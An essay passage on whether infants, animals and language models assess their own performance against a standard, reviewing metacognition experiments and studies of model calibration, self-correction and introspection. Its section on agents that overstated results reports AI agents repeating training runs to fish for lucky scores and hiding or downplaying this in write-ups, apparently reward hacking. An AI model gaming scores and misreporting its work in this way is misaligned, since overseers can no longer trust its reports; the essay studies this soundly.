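*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland lets such principles correct observations but doesn't let observations show that a principle was false. Suppose we believe that all cats are animals and discover that they have always been robots. On Haugeland's account, we would have to say there had never been any cats. It seems more natural to say we had been wrong about cats. Haugeland could accept this and keep his main point, that people can find out they are wrong when their own observations don't fit together.

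Something similar happens when Smith writes that 19 and 19 make 28 and then counts 38 eggs in the box. Her teacher and all her friends may have approved of the 28, but her count gives her a reason to doubt it. She had to learn to count first, probably from other people. Their correction can help explain how she came to be subject to a standard, even if their approval doesn't make her answers right.

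### Dogs, dominant apes and a creature on its own

Satne allows that sensitivity to correction can occur between members of different species. A dog that has picked up a shoe may look at its owner's face and drop the shoe. If we leave out the reference to concepts, her definition fits this as well as it fits the toddler's change of word. She doesn't think the dog and the child are alike in every way, since young children also generalise what they take to be correct and enforce it on others. She reports that chimpanzees can copy the use of a tool for a particular task but don't grasp its general purpose.

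Schmidt and Tomasello say that social norms seem to be unique to humans. Their notion of a norm is demanding, because a norm's force must come from what members of a group expect of each other and not from physical power. Suppose a dominant ape hits a smaller one for taking fruit, and the smaller one stops. This could be mere intimidation, even though it closely resembles the behaviour of Brandom's hominids with their sticks. We would have better evidence of a norm if apes with no interest in the fruit also intervened. *The emergence of human prosociality* makes the same point about people. Someone who obeys a convention may only want to avoid punishment, but an unaffected observer who enforces it seems to care about how the group does things.

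By this test, a creature that had always lived alone could have no social norms. Lo Presti (2015), in *Norms in Social Interaction*, says such a norm can apply only to a group of at least two people. For example, there is a correct distance to stand from someone in conversation, and a person who stands too close can expect the other to step back. If the standard were only what one person thought correct, nobody else could use it to correct her.

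This argument works for conversational distance, because people's reactions determine which distance is correct. It doesn't show that no standard applies to the castaway who counts 28 eggs where she expected 38. Satne's account implies only that she could not have learned to correct herself the way human children do. But if she expected the number of eggs to stay the same while she counted, and counted again when it seemed not to, she would be doing what Haugeland's observer does with the deer and the cow. Haugeland's test requires observations that can conflict and a commitment to resolving the conflict, but not a second observer. Someone who thinks the castaway could not have such a commitment needs a further argument, such as Verheggen's argument from triangulation.

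## What would show that an infant or an animal assesses its own performance?

Infants and animals can't explain why they do something, so psychologists have to judge from their behaviour whether they assess what they have done. Most of the relevant experiments concern metacognition, which is a creature's monitoring or control of its own mental performance.

### Simpler explanations of doubt

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues gave human volunteers and a bottlenose dolphin the same sort of task. On each trial, the subject could classify a tone as high or low, or make a third response that replaced the trial with an easier one. The people used the third response sparingly, for tones so near the dividing line that they were unsure how to classify them. The dolphin used it in almost exactly the same way.

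There are simpler explanations for the dolphin's behavior than that it knew when it was unsure. It may have learned to treat middling tones as another kind of sound with its own response, in which case it was classifying tones rather than assessing its own performance.

Past rewards could also explain the escapes. Suppose the dolphin's answers have earned it a fish 95% of the time for clear tones and 50% of the time for middling ones, and that escaping has been worth about as much to it as a 70% chance of a fish. If the dolphin always chooses the option that has brought more reward on average, it will answer when the tone is clear and escape when it is middling. Associative models explain apparent doubt in roughly this way. Feedback can also produce apparent doubt. If a buzzer sounds after every wrong answer, an animal that then hesitates may only be reacting to the buzzer.

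Each explanation needs its own control. Researchers can rule out a reaction to hard stimuli by comparing right and wrong answers to the same stimulus. They can rule out learned rewards by using new tasks, in which the animal has no history of winning and losing, or by withholding the results until the end of a block of trials. They can rule out feedback by measuring what the animal does before it has any sign of whether it was right.

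*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) discusses one more explanation for escaping, response competition. An animal might escape by default because nothing draws it towards either answer. Researchers can rule this out by offering the escape before the question appears, or by letting the animal bet on its answer afterwards.

### Monkeys that decline a test

Robert Hampton used the first of these methods in 2001. Two rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests after longer delays. When they had the choice, they still did well on the tests they took after long delays.

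The monkeys chose before they saw the test, so they weren't reacting to a confusing set of pictures. But they might have learned to decline after a long wait, which is an outside cue. Subias and colleagues describe a later experiment that addresses this possibility, in which researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to its brain. The monkey still used the option to decline appropriately. This is good evidence against reliance on outside cues, though it comes from one animal.

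In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to choose which of two pictures had appeared earlier in a list, but could decline some tests. They declined more often when the pictures had been close together in the list, which made the question harder. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys bet on their answers. After answering, a monkey could touch a high-confidence icon, which brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, or a low-confidence icon, which always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers. The same researchers found that monkeys could transfer what they had learned about expressing doubt to new tasks, which is hard to explain by the reward history of particular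 stimuli.

Researchers generally accept four conditions that Hampton proposed for metacognition. The animal must do something that an observer can score for accuracy, its performance must vary, it must do something else that regulates the first behaviour, and this second behaviour must improve its results. Hampton also requires the animal to rely on a private cue, such as the strength of a memory, rather than a public one that an observer could use.

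The last requirement may be too strict. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* reports that three chimpanzees moved a hand back and forth between pictures more as their choices became harder. People use their own hesitation to judge how sure they are, and a chimpanzee that skipped a question because it noticed itself wavering would seem to be monitoring its performance, even though anyone watching could see the wavering too. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of their metacognition depends on private states.

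### How good is a creature's confidence?

A bet gives researchers a second score besides accuracy. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and are confident about 70 of their answers:

| | Right, confident | Right, not confident | Wrong, confident | Wrong, not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| System B | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |

System A is confident about 86% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. System B is confident about 70% of each, so its confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right.

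Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from metacognitive bias, the overall tendency to be confident. A and B have the same bias but different sensitivity. One measure of sensitivity is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The area is 0.76 for A and 0.5 for B, which is chance level.

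This measure still depends partly on skill. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because she is right only by chance. The same person will usually seem better at judging her answers when the questions are easier. A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this using signal detection theory, which treats every stimulus as producing a noisy internal signal. If the task is to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, d′ is the distance between their average signals, in standard deviations of the noise. The larger a person's d′, the more easily she can tell the two kinds apart.

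Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence and answers come from the same signals, would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence. For such an observer, meta-d′ equals d′. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the answers has been lost by the time the person judges them.

Suppose A and B do a task with two equally common kinds of stimulus, and neither system favours one answer. An accuracy of 70% then corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. B's meta-d′ is 0 and A's is about 2.6, so A's efficiency is about 2.5, far above that of an ideal observer. An ideal observer with the same skill and bias would be confident about 53 right answers and 17 wrong ones, whereas A is confident about 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

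A can do this only if its confidence draws on information that didn't go into its answers, or if the model doesn't fit A. When A lacks confidence, it is right on only 10 of 30 trials, which is worse than guessing, so it could get 80 answers right instead of 70 by switching all 30. A person who notices a slip just after pressing the wrong key is in a similar position. She has evidence that her answer is wrong, not just doubts about it, and can correct it.

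Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures by slightly lowering confidence on some right answers and raising it on some wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should. In one large dataset, altering 2% of the trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. But Rahnev found no perfect measure. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave the same person noticeably different scores on different occasions.

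A good score also doesn't rule out the simplest explanation of the dolphin's behaviour. A device could signal confidence whenever a tone is far from the dividing line. If it classified 90% of those tones correctly and only 50% of the others, its confidence would help predict whether its answers were correct, even though it had never assessed one. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing trials of equal difficulty.

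### Rats that wait for water

Adam Kepecs and colleagues made such a comparison in 2008. Their rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went to one of two ports, depending on which odour was stronger. A correct choice earned a reward after a delay, but a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial before it found out whether it had been right (Medical Xpress, 2008).

The rats persisted longest after right answers to easy mixtures and least after wrong answers to easy mixtures, with hard mixtures in between. A rat that merely disliked hard mixtures would have given up equally quickly after right and wrong answers to the same mixture. The rats also had to decide whether to keep waiting before the reward arrived, so feedback on the current trial can't explain the difference.

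Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, measured how long ten rats would wait. After a right answer, water arrived at a random time between half a second and eight seconds later. On a small share of these trials the researchers withheld it, so that they could see how long a rat would wait when it was right. They compared the results with the best possible policy, which is to leave when the chance of water in the next moment is no longer worth the time:

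waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ]

Here C is the rat's confidence that it answered correctly, τ (1.5 seconds) describes how quickly the water tends to arrive, and k is the number of rewards per second the rat can expect if it starts again. If starting again brings a reward every 7.5 seconds on average, a rat that is 90% confident should wait about 5.4 seconds, and one that is 60% confident should wait about 2.7 seconds.

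The rats' behaviour fitted this model closely. For mixtures of intermediate difficulty, they were more often right when they waited longer. When the mixture was clearer, they waited longer after right answers but less long after wrong ones. Waiting time also seems to reflect rats' confidence much more accurately than reaction time does, based on the results in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*.

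Lak and colleagues then temporarily silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in four rats. These rats chose as accurately as before and waited just as long on average, but how long they waited became a less accurate predictor of whether they had chosen correctly. So choosing a port and assessing the choice depend on partly different processes, although the experiment doesn't show where in the brain confidence is first computed.

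The rat may be assessing something quite simple. In the model, its confidence depends on how far the mixture seems to be from 50:50. Suppose a 60:40 mixture happens to smell like 45:55 on one trial. The rat goes to the wrong port, but it doesn't wait long because 45:55 is close to 50:50. If the same mixture had smelled like 20:80, the rat would have waited longer at the wrong port. It judges the strength of the evidence behind its choice and has no other information about the mixture. An engineer could build a machine that did the same. Still, unlike the bottling machine with a faulty scale, the rat has an estimate of its own accuracy that affects what it does next.

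### Infants who search, switch and ask for help

Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, adapted the rats' task. Each of 29 eighteen-month-olds saw an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited between 3 and 12 seconds, and pointed to a box. The experimenter then pushed that box forward. The toy was in a pocket out of reach, so the infants never found it, but they searched longer when they had chosen the correct box.

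An infant might search longer when she remembers the toy well, without assessing her choice. Goupil and Kouider reply that search times should then have fallen as the delay grew and memories faded, but they found no significant overall effect of delay. Search times differed between right and wrong choices only at the 3-second delay, which was also the only delay at which the infants pointed correctly more often than chance.

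This reply is not conclusive. Memories probably vary in strength even after the same delay, and an infant with a strong memory would both choose the right box and search it longer. With 29 infants and at most eight test trials each, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest effect of delay.

In another experiment, 22 infants of the same age pointed to a box and on half the trials received one that they couldn't open. They could ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. After the shortest delay, they were more likely to stay with a right choice than with a wrong one. This looks very much like Satne's self-correction. The infant performs, evaluates and modifies without anyone showing disapproval in between.

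But the infant may only have answered the question twice. Perhaps she pointed to the left box from a vague memory, then remembered better and reached for the other. Her second choice would often correct her first even if she never evaluated the first. To rule this out, researchers would need a sign of error tied to the first response itself.

Goupil and Kouider looked for such a sign in 55 twelve-month-olds. A face flashed on one side of a screen, the infants looked to one side, and the face later reappeared where it had been. If the first flash lasted long enough to see, the infants waited longer for the face after looking to the correct side than after looking to the wrong one. Their brains also showed a larger electrical response after wrong looks. In adults, a similar response called the error-related negativity seems to reflect a comparison between what a person did and what she should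 have done. The infants' response came about 400 milliseconds after they looked, compared with about 100 milliseconds in adults.

This is better evidence that infants register their own errors, because the brain's response came after the infants looked the wrong way and before the face reappeared. But Goupil and Kouider could not determine how this response was related to how long the infants waited. The infants may have registered an error without using it to change what they did.

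Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, studied whether infants register doubt before they answer. They hid a toy from 80 infants aged 20 months and taught half of them that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing to where it was. When these infants pointed, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The difference came from fewer errors, since both groups pointed correctly on about the same share of all trials. The infants asked for help more often after longer delays and when a curtain had kept them from seeing where the toy went.

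The group that could ask for help also did better, by 69% to 57%, on trials where all the infants had seen the toy hidden. This suggests that they had not just learned to ask whenever the curtain had blocked their view. Learning from rewards is also an unlikely explanation, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and the rate of asking did not rise during the test. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, and they did no better than the group without that option.

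A child who asks for help has assessed her chances of succeeding, not an answer she has already given. She may also need to know whether a failure was her own fault. Gweon and Schulz found that 16-month-olds who couldn't make a toy work asked for help more often when they, rather than the toy, were the likelier cause of the failure. *Growing Communicators* reports that toddlers outside the laboratory also sought information or help from their caregivers, about five times an hour.

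### When chimpanzees check again

Subias and colleagues find a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their mental processes. The evidence is less clear for capuchin monkeys, which often look into containers when they already know what is inside and rarely use an escape response even when the penalty for mistakes is high. These failures show that an animal can be intelligent and well trained and still not pass these tests.

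A recent experiment in the review, by O'Madagain and colleagues, bears on whether self-assessment has to begin with correction by others. Chimpanzees and children saw two rewards through a window and chose between the boxes that held them. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that lenses made the other reward look larger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds tended to look inside again before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. When a partner pointed to the box the participant had not chosen, children of both ages tended to look again, but chimpanzees ignored the pointing.

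The three-year-olds' behaviour fits Satne's account well, since they responded to another person's dissent but not to a conflict in what they had seen. The chimpanzees did the opposite. They had reason to doubt their choice because two views of the boxes conflicted, much as Haugeland's observer doubts that she saw a deer. Sensitivity to correction may be how children come to check many of their beliefs, but an ape can apparently check a choice without caring whether others agree.

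### Doubt without a thought about oneself

Peter Carruthers accepts that animals behave as if they were unsure, but he doubts that they represent their own minds. As Subias and colleagues explain, he and Williams think an animal may only be assessing risks in its surroundings or reacting to a feeling such as anxiety. A monkey with a faint memory of a picture may feel anxious about the test and take the safe food without thinking "I have forgotten." Similarly, an ape that looks into a tube may simply be curious.

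Josef Perner makes a related distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An animal can be uncertain, and act accordingly, without knowing that it is uncertain. Most behavioural tests can't distinguish these two cases, because in both the animal declines the test or looks again.

To test whether an animal assesses its own performance, some researchers look for cases in which its confidence changes but its accuracy doesn't. In one experiment, monkeys expressed different levels of confidence about high-contrast and low-contrast pictures, although they were equally accurate on both. In other experiments, disrupting part of a monkey's frontal cortex made it worse at betting on its answers but didn't affect how accurate the answers were. These results show that confidence isn't just a by-product of getting the answer right, but they don't show that the monkey knows it is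 confident, since a high-contrast picture might only make it feel more at ease.

Joëlle Proust argues that a creature can evaluate its own performance through feelings of knowing, uncertainty or confidence. It can have these feelings without concepts or anything like a sentence in its mind. She and others call this procedural metacognition. The creature might follow a simple policy, such as looking for more information when something is hard to remember, without representing that policy. Declarative metacognition, by contrast, involves thoughts about one's own mental states, which a person could report. *Developing a Reflective Mind* makes a similar division for children, with basic forms of metacognition present in infancy and explicit self-reflection coming later.

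Carruthers and Proust could describe the anxious monkey in much the same way and still disagree about whether to call its behaviour metacognition. For deciding whether the monkey responds to a standard, it matters more what its anxiety depends on. If the anxiety grows when the monkey is likely to be wrong and leads it to change course, the monkey is sensitive to its own errors, even without a concept of error. Davidson would say that the monkey still has no beliefs, but he has no obvious reason to deny this sensitivity. If the anxiety depends only on what the monkey stands to lose, it isn't an assessment of performance. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by varying the size of the penalty and the difficulty of the task independently.

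The feelings of confidence that Proust describes also resemble the sense of fit that Ginsborg attributes to a child who says 42 after 40, in that neither requires a rule. But Ginsborg's child takes 42 to be appropriate, whereas a confident rat may only expect to get water.

### The same answer under a different rule

The rat's expectation of water doesn't show which standard the rat is responding to. The researchers made the port for the stronger odour the correct one and delivered water accordingly, so the rat's waiting fits both "choose the port for the stronger odour" and "choose the port where water will come". The rule appears in the formula for confidence only as a fixed boundary at 50%. A rat can estimate how likely it is to have fallen on the wrong side of that boundary without being sensitive to what set the boundary.

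A better test would keep the stimulus and the response the same and change the standard. Suppose a child has learned two sorting games, one by colour and one by shape. She is given a card with a blue boat and puts it in a tray marked with a blue rabbit rather than one marked with a red boat. A light shows which game she is playing only after she has done so. Her choice is right if the game is colour and wrong if it is shape. Before anyone reacts, the experimenter records how long she waits for a prize at that tray and whether she moves the card.

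Since the light comes on after she has chosen, the card can't have been harder to sort in one game than in the other, and she should hesitate equally over the choice in both, on average. If she leaves the card where it is in the colour game and moves it in the shape game, her assessment depends on the rule in force. Researchers could run a similar test with rats by playing a sound after the choice to indicate whether the boundary was at 50% or 70%. A rat that had treated a 60:40 mixture as above the boundary would be right if the boundary was at 50% and wrong if it was at 70%.

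The child might merely have learned to move cards when the shape light comes on. To exclude this, some cards must already be in the right tray for shape, so that moving them would be a mistake. The experimenter should also use new pictures, for which the child can't have memorised the right combination of card, tray and light. To control for rewards, both trays could contain the same prize on some trials, and the child would know this. If she still moved a misplaced card, the hope of a prize wouldn't explain why.

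Subias and colleagues suggest a related method, switching animals between tasks within a session to find out whether they handle uncertainty in one general way or use a separate strategy for each task. But if the stimuli and responses change along with the task, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the standard. The experiments with the puppet Max come closer, because his announcement changed the standard for the same action, but the children were judging someone else's performance.

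A child who passed the card test would show that she assesses the same act differently under different rules, which none of the waiting, betting or help-seeking experiments shows. This would not answer Kripke's sceptic, who could still find other rules that fit everything she had done. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a young child might understand both games and still find it hard to switch from one to the other.

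## Do language models assess their own answers against a standard?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving each possible next token a probability. Developers first train it to predict a large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy human raters and solve problems. Researchers can adapt many of the tests designed for rats and infants to language models, and can also ask a model how sure it is. But the text it was trained on contains many examples of people expressing doubt and correcting themselves, so a model could produce words of doubt or correction without assessing its answers.

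### Confidence that matches accuracy

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models could give well-calibrated scores to answers to multiple-choice questions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that well-calibrated confidence may still not help anyone find a model's mistakes. A model that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

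*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In at least 10,000 trials per task, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from one to five. Metacognitive efficiency, which compares a system's confidence with that of an ideal observer of equal skill, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5 scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on all three tasks. The models also tended to avoid an answer when the prompt described it as risky, though only GPT-5 did so consistently.

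Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models really monitor themselves. The models' confidence might only reflect how easy or familiar a question looks, like a device that signals confidence whenever a tone is clear. Cacioli describes the probability a model gives to the words of its own answer as a measure of fluency. In four models with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this probability gave some indication of whether the answer was correct. But on one of the two sets of questions, it was most informative in the least accurate model and least informative in the most accurate one. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models that state their confidence in words are mostly overconfident.

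A harder test is whether confidence affects what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they added the option not to answer, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline much better than difficulty did, where difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs. This counts against the idea that it was only reacting to hard questions. However, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Three other models behaved similarly, but the researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time.

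The same researchers then intervened in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each token. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they added a pattern typical of low-confidence trials, and 7.0% when they added one typical of high-confidence trials. These patterns therefore influence the decision to decline. But they may partly reflect an inclination to decline as well as confidence, because the researchers selected the trials by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to declining.

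### Correcting an answer without feedback

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models failed to improve their reasoning when asked to review it without outside help, and sometimes made it worse. Later results are more mixed. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct, and had the model answer again, without telling it which answers were wrong.

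Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it almost always gave a different one, which was right about a third of the time. Since the model always chose its most probable words, the improvement wasn't just luck from randomly sampling a second answer.

Like the infants who reached for the other box, the model might have answered twice and done better the second time. The researchers therefore looked for a sign of error tied to the first answer. They measured activity at the line break right after that answer, when the model had processed the question and the answer but not the request to check. They used this activity to predict which wrong answers the model would reject. The predictions scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, while the best prediction from the model's outward behaviour, including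 its stated confidence, scored 0.72.

Kumaran and colleagues also corrupted the model's representation of the answer, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the normal activity at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only the activity at the line break did not reduce it, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

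The model does more than the rats that waited for water. A rat's confidence seemed to come from the same evidence as its choice, whereas the model's assessment partly differs from the process that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to failing to recall a fact but recognising that a suggested answer is wrong. The model was even better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, so its assessment isn't specifically about its own performance. That is no reason to deny that it responds to a standard, since a proofreader can use the same knowledge on her own work and on other people's.

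A more serious worry is that a check may be superficial. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leonardo Bertolazzi and others, who found that small models detect arithmetic errors by matching digits. Such a check could catch "7 + 4 = 11, so the answer is 12" but miss "7 + 4 = 12, so the answer is 12", because it would respond to whether the digits match rather than to the rules of addition.

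Training for reasoning has changed how often models correct themselves. In this training, developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long workings, and reward those that lead to the right answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models without such training often failed to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%, and it fell by 89.3% when the researchers added the word "Wait" after the error. Several reasoning models produce such words themselves, most often when their output contains an error. The datasets used to train other models to follow instructions rarely contain such words.

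Models seem to have been able to correct errors before they were trained for reasoning, and the training made them use this ability more. But because the researchers added "Wait" after errors, the result doesn't show whether a model would leave a right answer alone. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal after the answer and suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on it, although they didn't test this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives the idea some support, since it found that confidence forms in both reasoning and non-reasoning models while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating.

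### Reports of injected thoughts

Researchers can also test whether a model's reports about its internal states are true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activity. On some trials they then added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on control trials they added nothing. They could then check each report against what they had injected.

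According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. In one example, Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought immediately, so it doesn't seem to have inferred it from its own writing. Some details, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense", were probably embellishment.

The model may only have detected that something was unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites work in which models that reproduced the effect couldn't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to their input. Injections might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test without a yes-or-no answer in which a model still did better than chance.

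How a model responds also depends heavily on training. *Latent Introspection* reports that the probabilities inside Qwen-32B, an open model, showed signs that it had registered an injection even when its written answer denied one. In another study, models detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy after a small amount of extra training.

Detecting an injected thought is different from assessing an answer, just as noticing a tune in one's head is different from judging it right or wrong. But these experiments show that a model's report can depend on the state it describes, so a model that writes that it is unsure may not be merely imitating what people write.

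### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, turn Kripke's argument into a set of tests. A model's training examples, like Jones's past sums, are finite and fit many rules, and they still do when a few more correct answers are added. Barman and colleagues therefore test the same rule on longer numbers. If a system has learned addition, they expect its accuracy to fall gradually, for instance because of limited memory, but not to collapse.

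Researchers trained several models on 50,000 sums, limiting the length of the numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94% of sums right within that range, 0.1% when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and none when they were three or four digits longer. Lucie-7B, trained on up to 30 digits, fell from 98.6% to 13.6% and then to 2.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, fell from 76% within that range to zero beyond it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B position labels that lined up the columns, it scored 92% within the range, 73% just beyond it and 34% further out.

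In other experiments, researchers tested ten models without training them on the task. One set had 500 questions, such as whether three points lay on a line. Each prompt stated the rule and asked the model to show its working, and the researchers checked the working behind every right answer.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with sound working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
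| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.2% | 3.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so a model that answered every question could score about 50% by guessing. OLMo's score of 57.4% is therefore weak evidence that it applied the rules, and its working confirms this.

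The test of abstraction used word problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use it on a problem about a laboratory selling ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. With numbers as long as 13 digits, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time but reached the right answer only 2.3% of the time. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in the arithmetic, because with numbers of that size Qwen3-32B scored hardly better solving the problems directly (45.3%) than using its formula (43.5%).

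The test of recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output) gave the models a method for adding column by column. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct working. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model gave the right answer, 96,460, although its working led to 100,000. The two totals conflict, as Smith's written 28 conflicts with the 38 eggs in the box, and the model did not resolve the conflict.

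All ten models are small or medium-sized, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models. They didn't test the strongest models of 2026 or let any model use a calculator. The results are good evidence about these models under these conditions, but not about language models in general.

### Would the same slips count against people?

People also make more mistakes in longer sums. Suppose Jones is equally likely to slip in every column and gets 90% of five-digit sums right. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns, so she should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of those right. Qwen3-32B got 39%, not much worse than we would expect from scattered slips. If this decline alone proved that the model lacked the rule, we would have to say much the same about Jones.

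The other declines are harder to explain as scattered slips. The same calculation predicts that Llama-3.1-70B would get about 25% of 35-digit sums right, but it got none. If the specially trained Llama-3.2-1B had made only scattered slips, it would have scored about 90% on numbers one or two digits longer than those it trained on, but it scored 0.1%.

Even a sudden collapse doesn't show what the model was doing before it, just as the burnt wire's failure didn't show what the wire was computing. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to add. A person who could see only the first 15 digits of each number would also fail, even if she still understood addition. Position labels help the models, which suggests that some of their difficulty is in representing the numerals rather than in adding them.

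How people respond to a slip may matter more. Jones can write the sum out again and compare the totals, and if they differ she will usually look for a mistake. Qwen3-32B had two different totals and didn't compare them, but it wasn't told to, and it might have done so with its reasoning mode on.

### Agents that overstated their results

Research is harder to check than a sum, because there is no simple procedure for telling whether it is good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, worked as agents and ran their own experiments. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen. After an adjustment for the extra time it took, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's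 gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both write-ups implied success, but the agents had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. Sol didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

The transcripts suggest that the agents recognised the problem, even though this looks like poor self-assessment. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The agents resemble the bored child who sees that 171 is wrong and hands it in anyway. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what the score should measure), but they can't rule out confusion or incoherence. An agent that does this on purpose may be responding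 very accurately to the score as its standard, rather than to the quality of the research.

In another study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the fault seems to lie more in the assessment itself. Agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers partly blamed the agents' poor judgement of what was good enough to publish and their failure to abandon approaches that weren't working.

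### Is training a kind of correction?

Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and use their choices to adjust a model's parameters. This involves approval and disapproval, as Satne's sensitivity to correction does. But the toddler sees her father frown and tries another word. A training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more likely, and nothing in the model has to register that anyone disapproved. The parrot is closer to the toddler than the model is, because the parrot's own brain does the learning.

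During training, one could reasonably count the model and the training algorithm together as the learner, just as a rat includes the mechanism that makes it avoid a taste after an illness. But developers normally release the model without the algorithm. The released model keeps the dispositions that past corrections produced, but further corrections no longer change its parameters. Similarly, a person who lost the ability to learn would keep her vocabulary, but corrections would no longer change how she used it.

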